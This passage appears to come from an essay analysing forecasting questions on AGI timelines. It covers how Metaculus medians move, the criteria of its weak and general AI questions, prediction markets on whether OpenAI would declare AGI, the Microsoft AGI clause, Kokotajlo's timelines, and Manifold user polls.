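The community prediction can also change without anyone changing their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20% have a community prediction of 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the community prediction becomes 50%.

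A question about the median should use the exact term "community prediction", because Metaculus also used to calculate a "Metaculus Prediction", which weighted forecasters with a more complicated model and was retired in November 2024. The question should also specify the default settings, which exclude bots' forecasts. If Metaculus made a minor change to its formula before the deadline, its administrators would accept the new number. If the change were substantial, they would generally look for a figure calculated the old way, or a close equivalent, and annul the question if there wasn't one.

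### Two sets of tests

The weak AGI question and the general AI question each have four tests, which *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post, sets out in full:

| | Weak AGI (question 3479) | General AI (question 5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
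| Knowledge and language | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Technical skill | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT maths, working from images, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt |
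| Acting in a world | Explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given a suitable robot body |

In both cases one unified system has to pass all four, as The Decoder points out. A company couldn't qualify by bundling a chatbot with a separate program that plays Atari games.

The general AI question can also resolve without a demonstration, either through a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria or through a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. Anyone forecasting the date of general AI is therefore partly forecasting what a company or a small panel will say.

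"The Metaculus AGI date" could refer to the median for the weak AGI question or the one for the general AI question, and in October 2026 the two were more than three years apart. In the Manifold list of 2026 predictions mentioned earlier, one answer resolves YES if Metaculus's AGI estimate is earlier than 2030 at some point during the year. The weak AGI median already met that condition in June, while the general AI median was still ten months too late in October.

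Metaculus has a main question on the date of weak AGI and a conditional version tied to whether China would have a frontier AI lab before 2026, and even a careful reader could confuse the two. At the end of 2024, the conditional version, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known*, had a median of April 2026, while the main question's median was in the last three months of 2026.

A forecaster also can't safely work out one median from others. When *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compared the two AGI questions, their medians were 14 April 2026 and 26 January 2031, about 57 months apart. A third Metaculus question was about the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, which had the same definition as general AI, according to the post. Its median was 26 months. In Metaculus's figures for October 2026, the gap between the first two medians had narrowed to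 38 months, and the third question's median was 28 months.

Commenters on the post suggested that different people were answering the three questions, or that some had forgotten to update their forecasts. One also pointed out that the medians needn't match even if the same people answered every question consistently. For example, three forecasters might expect weak AGI in 2026, 2028 and 2040, and general AI one, ten and two years later, in 2027, 2038 and 2042. The median dates, 2028 and 2038, are ten years apart, but the median gap is two years.

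### Hardly any questions use these medians

Questions that resolve on either median at a set date are very rare, if any exist. The Manifold answer about 2030 comes close, but it covers a whole year and doesn't specify which median. Two markets discussed earlier, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* and Manifold's market on whether the general AI question is too weak, mention the AGI questions but don't depend on their medians.

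Charles Dillon's study of Metaculus's AI questions may include another case. He set apart one date question as a "meta question", the only resolved date question for which an early answer didn't clearly suggest faster AI progress. But his post doesn't describe the question or give its forecast, so we can't use it to judge how well people predict an AGI median.

Metaculus advises against making one of its questions depend on another, which may be one reason for the shortage. There are no opening forecasts to compare with results, so the past medians are the next best evidence.

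### The medians since 2020

| Date | Weak AGI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | Users' comments |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Users' comments |
| Spring 2022 | 2043, falling to 2036 | Mid-2057 | Users' comments; The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Winter 2024–25 | 11 December 2026, then 14 October 2026 | – | Metaculus |
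| 22 February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| November 2025 | – | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

The oldest rows are the least certain. The users who gave the figures for 2020 and 2021 very probably meant the weak AGI question when they wrote in spring 2022 about Metaculus's date for "the first AGI", though that phrase sounds like the general AI question. The web address of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* still contains an older title, which asks about "the first artificial general intelligence system" without the word "weakly". The figures also fit the weak question, since The Decoder puts its median at October 2042 about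 a year before its 2023 article, close to where the users saw the date start falling, and puts the general AI median at 2057. Assigning the users' figures to the general AI question would give a very different history, and quoting the question's number avoids that mistake.

The general AI question didn't open until 23 August 2020, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). The early swings in the median for the weak AGI question probably mean little, because that question started with only about 20 forecasters. By the square-root rule, four or five people could have moved the median substantially.

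### News or newcomers?

The best-documented movement is the fall in spring 2022, when the weak AGI median dropped from 2043 to 2039 in about a week and soon reached 2036. Users mostly attributed this to a batch of new AI research papers, which had also caused much worried discussion online. But one user noticed that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month.

Those 70 newcomers could have caused most of the change. If nobody else had updated, their forecasts would have had about 87% of the total weight. Some of the original forecasters surely did update, so the totals aren't enough to separate the effect of their updates from that of the newcomers. Another user said at the time that it would help to know whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with earlier dates had arrived.

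The papers may also have brought in the newcomers, in which case the news moved the median partly by changing who was forecasting.

By 2023, the weak AGI median had fallen to January 2026, and the question had 747 forecasters. The Decoder wrote that advances in AI, especially in language models, were "probably" the reason. This is plausible, since the general AI median fell by even more over the same year, but the article doesn't separate the effect of new models from the effect of new forecasters.

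The same doubt applies to the summer of 2026. If the weak AGI question gained 100 forecasters and nobody else updated, the newcomers would have had about 70% of the weight by October. The general AI median moved even further, by 27 months, although its number of forecasters stayed at about 1,900, rounded to the nearest hundred. That suggests existing forecasters changed their minds, but doesn't prove it, since the rounding could hide several dozen newcomers.

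### How far off "no change" would have been

Suppose someone had predicted at various points that a median would be the same about a year later. Here is how far it actually moved:

| Question | Period | Months | Movement of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | August 2020 to October 2021 | 14 | 15 years later |
| Weak AGI | Spring 2022 to 2023 | About 12 | 10 to 17 years earlier |
| Weak AGI | August 2025 to July 2026 | 11 | 16 months later |
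| General AI | Spring 2022 to 2023 | About 12 | About 26 years earlier |
| General AI | February 2025 to June 2026 | 16 | 34 months later |
| General AI | November 2025 to October 2026 | 11 | 31 months earlier |

A forecast of no change would have missed by more than a year every time. Three of the moves were towards later dates and three towards earlier ones, so always shifting the forecast in one direction wouldn't have helped. In ESPAI, by contrast, the HLMI date has moved earlier in every wave.

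Six comparisons are very few, and they aren't independent. The two falls from 2022 to 2023 reflect much the same change of opinion, and the last two periods overlap. The dates are also just those for which somebody happened to save a page or write down a number, and the choice of day can matter a lot. For the weak AGI question, the error for 2022 is 17 years starting from the 2043 median and 10 years starting from the 2036 median a few weeks later. Someone who started in August 2025 would have been 16 months off in July 2026 but only five months off in October.

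There is also a reason to expect a median to drift later while its question stays open. If forecasters give a 40% chance to the next year and the event doesn't happen, they have to reassign that 40%, presumably mostly to later dates.

For example, the later of the two winter 2024–25 copies of Metaculus's weak AGI forecast gave quartiles of 1 September 2025, 14 October 2026 and 8 May 2029. By 20 June 2026, roughly 43% of the probability was on dates that had passed. If forecasters had removed that 43% and scaled up the rest, the new median would have been the date at which the old distribution reached 71.5%, around December 2028. The actual median that day was 23 June 2028, so this rule would have missed by about six months. Predicting no change would have missed by 20 months.

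By October, "no change" would have been the more accurate forecast. The same rule gives a median of about May 2029, but forecasters had moved to September 2027, so the rule would have been 20 months too late and "no change" 11 months too early. The drift is real, but a change of opinion over one summer reversed it.

"No change" is not a sensible forecast for the weak AGI median in October 2027, because the current median, 3 September 2027, will have passed. By then, either the question will have resolved and there will be no current median, or the median will almost certainly be later. Removing the dates before October 2027 from the October 2026 forecasts would put the median near the end of 2029. A question about next year's weak AGI median therefore needs a rule for what happens if weak AGI arrives first, because that could easily be the most likely single reason for having no answer.

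### A worked example for 2030

The general AI median is further away, so it makes a better test case. Take this question:

> At 12:00 UTC on 15 October 2027, will the community prediction on Metaculus question 5121 be earlier than 1 January 2030? If question 5121 has already resolved, this question will be annulled.

For a Yes, the median would need to move just over ten months earlier from 8 November 2030. In the two latest comparisons for this question, it moved 34 months over a 16-month period and 31 months over an 11-month period. Random movements tend to grow with the square root of time, so these correspond to about 29 and 32 months over a year. That suggests a bell curve with a standard deviation of roughly 31 months. If the curve is centred on the current median, the earlier threshold calculation gives a 37% chance of Yes.

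This leaves out the drops in 2022 and 2023, when the general AI median was 35 years away and had much more room to move. The answer doesn't depend very heavily on the width of the curve. Halving the standard deviation gives 26%, and doubling it gives 43%. If the curve is centred on the current median, the answer can't exceed 50% at any width, because the threshold is earlier than the centre.

The answer also depends on where the bell curve is centred. If general AI hasn't arrived by October 2027, some of the probability on earlier dates will have shifted to later ones. Moving the centre six months later to allow for this lowers the answer from 37% to 30%. A forecaster might reasonably say 30%, though 25% or 40% would be hard to argue against. The bell curve also gives too much probability to very early dates, since the median is unlikely to be earlier than the day it is read.

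The wording of the deadline would matter more than any of these adjustments. If the median only had to be earlier than 2030 *at any point* during the year, as in the Manifold answer, a brief dip would be enough. For a number that moves randomly in small steps with no drift, the chance of crossing a line at some point is twice the chance of being beyond it at the end, so the 37% would become 74%.

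Forecasters can also move the number they'd be scored on. A new forecast among 1,800 has about 1.2% of the weight and could shift the weak AGI median by a week or two.

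## Questions on announcements, personal timelines and user polls

A forecaster can shift a Metaculus median slightly by entering a new forecast, but has no such influence over a company's announcement. The company controls its own wording, and it may have commercial reasons to claim AGI early or to avoid the term altogether. Forecasters therefore need to consider the company's interests as well as the technology. The interests of the people responding also matter, to a lesser degree, in questions about one researcher's timelines or a poll of a platform's users.

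### Would OpenAI call GPT-5 AGI?

Metaculus hosted the question *Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?* When 113 people had forecast, the community prediction was 1% and the mean was 5.5%, so a minority must have given much higher answers. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the question resolved No.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* counted only statements made on release, but these could be blog posts, press releases or remarks by key executives. About two weeks before the release, traders put the chance at 9%. The market resolved No on 8 August, without waiting 30 days. It had only 16 traders, and the most successful made a profit of 15 mana, so nobody had much reason to correct the price.

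If both forecasts had stood the whole time a question was open, 1% would have earned a Baseline score of +98.6 and 9% would have earned +86.4. The 1% forecast scored higher, but a single No resolution isn't enough to tell which forecast was closer to the true probability, because both made No likely.

RyanBeck (2024) asked on Metaculus, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* The community prediction was 5% at one point, with half of the forecasters between 2% and 10%, and was 1% by November 2025. Metaculus also ran a version of the question in a forecasting tournament for AI systems and resolved that version No.

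### Paying out on a hint

Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* was far larger, with about 1,800 traders and a trading volume of a million mana by July 2025. Its creator, firstuserhere, worried that OpenAI might claim AGI privately, so the market also covered actions that OpenAI had reserved for when it achieved AGI. The main example was withholding a system from Microsoft, whose licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology.

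| Date | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| 29 November 2024 | 30% |
| 15 December 2024 | 24% |
| 17 January 2025 | 33% |
| 22 February 2025 | 22% |
| 10 July 2025 | 19% |

Between the December and January prices, traders argued about two pieces of news. OpenAI had announced that its o3 model beat people on a benchmark called ARC-AGI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Some traders thought this counted as hinting. Others replied that "hint" had a special meaning in this market, and by mid-January the market's title included "[read description]". Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that on 20 January Altman tried to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. That may help explain the lower price in February, though other causes are possible.

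One trader on Manifold complained that executives might invoke the AGI clause just to get out of a contract, and the market would then resolve Yes even if nobody thought AGI existed. The market's creator, firstuserhere, had promised to judge hints personally and not to trade, but later deleted their account, which left the decision to Manifold's moderators. A trader called Primer pointed out that people were now betting on how a moderator would interpret what the creator had meant, or would have meant had they known about later changes to the contract.

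Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* did not count hints but did count a claim by any top executive, naming Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Early in 2025, one purchase of No shares lowered the price from 23% to 15%. Both prices were well above the 5% on RyanBeck's question, even though that question covered a claim by any major lab, which should be at least as likely as a claim by OpenAI alone. The Manifold traders may have expected a looser reading of "claim", and they may also have been more excitable.

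### What a declaration was worth to OpenAI

For years, declaring AGI could have changed OpenAI's business. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the contract from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its pre-AGI technologies to Microsoft. OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and later systems would fall outside the licence. According to Fortune (2025), observers saw this power as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

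In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Some Manifold traders took the profit test as proof that OpenAI couldn't claim AGI for years. Others answered that a market on whether OpenAI will claim AGI depends only on the claim, regardless of profits.

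The two companies changed the terms again in October 2025. As OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the result:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.
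- Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, but it could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI.

The last point undermined firstuserhere's market, because its main example of a hint was withholding a post-AGI system from Microsoft, and the new agreement gave Microsoft access to such systems. firstuserhere had promised to change the criteria if the contract stopped working as a signal, but was no longer there to do it.

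In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the October terms still held, but they replaced those terms with an agreement that Microsoft announced on 27 April. Under the new agreement, OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force.

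OpenAI has lost a financial reason to declare AGI, but its executives can also use the word more freely if it no longer starts a dispute over billions of dollars. A declaration is therefore not necessarily less likely than before, and forecasts from before April 2026 are an unreliable guide to what the company will say now.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At a press briefing for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), which cites a report in The New Stack. When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also quotes him predicting that people will later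 date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

News organisations reported the briefing differently. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), published by Axios, said executives thought the model *could* mark the arrival of AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) presented this as a definite claim. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Altman had called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term" only days before the launch.

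Whether OpenAI had "announced AGI" therefore depends on the rules of each market. Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money, both offer contracts on the subject. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* list two from Kalshi, and Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* tracks one from Polymarket. Here is how Brockman's remarks would probably fare under four sets of rules:

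| Market | What counts | Would the remarks be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, OpenAI in 2025 | A claim by OpenAI or a top executive | Quite possibly, if he had made them in 2025 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Doubtful, since he avoided a formal declaration |
| Kalshi, any company | An explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI; "near-AGI" and "AGI-level" don't count | Probably not |
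| Polymarket, OpenAI | A consensus of credible reporting | Unclear, because the reports differ |

Four days after the briefing, the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still presented OpenAI's announcement as something for bettors to predict. It also mentions the claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AGI had arrived. Under Kalshi's longer rule, a claim like that would count only if Huang meant that Nvidia itself had achieved AGI.

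In April 2026, Kalshi traders put the chance of an announcement by OpenAI at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. In May, Polymarket's price for an announcement before 2027 was 14%, but trading volume over the previous day was only ten dollars.

It helps to estimate the chance of a vague declaration separately from the chance of a clear one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to an unmistakable declaration and a 20% chance to a vague one like Brockman's. If she thinks the person resolving the question would accept a vague one a quarter of the time, she should answer 6%, and 5 of those 6 points come from the vague declaration. Copying the 1% from the GPT-5 question would be risky, because a 1% forecast gets a Baseline score of −564 if the answer is Yes. A 5% forecast scores better on average than a 1% forecast if the true chance is above about 2.5%.

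### Daniel Kokotajlo's timelines

A question can also depend on whether one person changes their mind. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published on 3 April 2025. Manifold's *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025) asked whether language models released later that year would disappoint him enough to make him expect AGI later.

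For a Yes, Kokotajlo had to lengthen his timeline and publicly attribute the change to those releases. If he lengthened it because of a war in Taiwan or a market crash, the question would resolve No. One trader recalled that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 soon after GPT-4.5 came out and had struggled to estimate how much that model had contributed to the change. In response, the creator ruled that "slightly influenced" by the releases would be enough but "just barely influenced" would not.

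In July 2025, when the price was 41%, the market's criteria contradicted themselves. If Kokotajlo made no public comment on the releases, the market would resolve No according to one list and N/A according to another. The right price depended on which list applied, until the creator later removed silence from the N/A list. Similarly, when a question doesn't say what happens if a survey never appears, the right price depends on how the question would then be resolved.

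In November, replying to a post about the model GPT-5.1 Codex Max, Kokotajlo wrote that his team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still". One trader thought this satisfied the criteria. His reply clearly shows the direction of the change, but a reader has to infer the cause from the post he was replying to.

A forecaster's timeline could lengthen for reasons other than weak AI systems. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared actual progress on coding tasks with forecasts by Kokotajlo's team. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory on the team's original graph, which contained an error, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model. So the same AI systems could look disappointing or slightly ahead of schedule, depending on the forecast used. If a forecaster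 lengthens his timeline after correcting his own forecasting model, a market on whether new releases changed his mind should resolve No.

By 18 December the price on Manifold was 90%. The market would still resolve N/A if Kokotajlo made conflicting comments that obscured his overall view, so traders may have thought Yes was less than 90% likely. For example, a trader who gave 72% to Yes, 8% to No and 20% to N/A would have thought 90% a fair price (72 ÷ 80).

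The question's creator had decided to wait until the end of the year, in case a strong model in the autumn reversed the effect of a weak one in the summer. Kokotajlo shortened his timelines in April 2026, so a question about whether they were longer than a year earlier could have had different answers in December and the spring.

The creator tagged Kokotajlo and invited him to comment on the market. This is an easy way to get a clear statement, but it lets the person a question is about deliberately decide how it resolves. Traders had a similar worry about Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which depended on an acknowledgement from Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two AI researchers who had disagreed about how fast AI would progress. One trader feared that somebody would admit to losing by the letter of the bet but claim to have been right in spirit.

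### Polls of Manifold users

Manifold users have also run a monthly poll on whether weak AGI exists. The poll leaves AGI undefined, except that a "weak" system doesn't need to handle physical objects. When a related Manifold market opened in 2024, a third of respondents answered Yes, and a trend line pointed to a majority by February 2025.

The market asked whether a majority of voters would recognise weak superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within six months of a majority recognising weak AGI. The six months would start in the first month when more people voted Yes than No on AGI. The market would also resolve Yes if a majority recognised superintelligence first, although that order would make no sense.

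Resolving a question on the *first* month with a Yes majority makes an early date more likely, because each poll is another opportunity for a majority to occur by chance. The same is true of LEAP's question about AGI before 2100. If 45% of users believe weak AGI exists and a new random sample of 50 votes each month, the probability of a Yes majority is about 20% in any one month, but the probability of at least one in six months is about 73%.

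A majority probably didn't form as early as the trend line suggested. In April 2025, traders on *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* gave 2024 a 4% chance and 2025 a 17% chance. That's weak evidence about the monthly poll, since the market had only five traders and its poll didn't specify *weak* AGI.

The poll behind this market is supposed to take place at the start of each year and ask whether there was AGI in the year before. The creator, ScroogeMcDuck, left AGI undefined to see which meaning people eventually settle on. When the poll about 2024 was due, ScroogeMcDuck was taking a break from the site, and another user posted one instead. The rules don't cover whether a substitute poll counts.

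They also let voters judge each year only once. Suppose 40% say in January 2027 that AGI existed in 2026, and 60% say in January 2029 that it existed in 2028. The market would resolve to 2028, even if nearly everyone had by then decided, as Brockman expects, that AGI dated from 2026.

Traders can vote in the polls that decide their bets. ScroogeMcDuck excludes results that somebody has "botted, hacked or manipulated", but it's hard to tell whether an ordinary user voted sincerely. The creator of another Manifold market, on whether GPT-5's launch would change the site's own odds of an AI catastrophe, tried to make manipulation harder by taking the starting price from the midnight before the launch and the final price from an undisclosed time about a month later. Anyone trying to distort the result would have to keep the price up for days instead of minutes, though the creator still warned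 that somebody might spend 1,000 mana trying.

### Speed, clarity and motives

Questions about a company can resolve quickly when they concern a particular launch, as the GPT-5 market did. A question about one person may have to wait for a statement that the person isn't obliged to make. Polls produce a number as soon as voting ends, but someone has to post them first.

Poll results are also the least open to dispute, though what people mean by "AGI" can change from year to year. With companies and individuals, disputes are usually about whether a remark went far enough to resolve the question. Companies have the strongest motive to choose their words for effect. Kokotajlo has a published scenario to defend and a reputation for honest forecasting to protect, which could pull his statements in different directions.

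An official body could publish on a regular schedule with less commercial pressure. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for example, normally sets its Doomsday Clock every January as a time before midnight, so a question about the next setting would be easy to resolve. But the setting also reflects nuclear weapons and climate change, so the clock could move closer to midnight even if the Bulletin's view of AI stayed the same. The International AI Safety Report covers only AI, but it's a long review of evidence without a single headline number. A question writer would have to choose a particular finding and hope the next edition covers it in comparable words.
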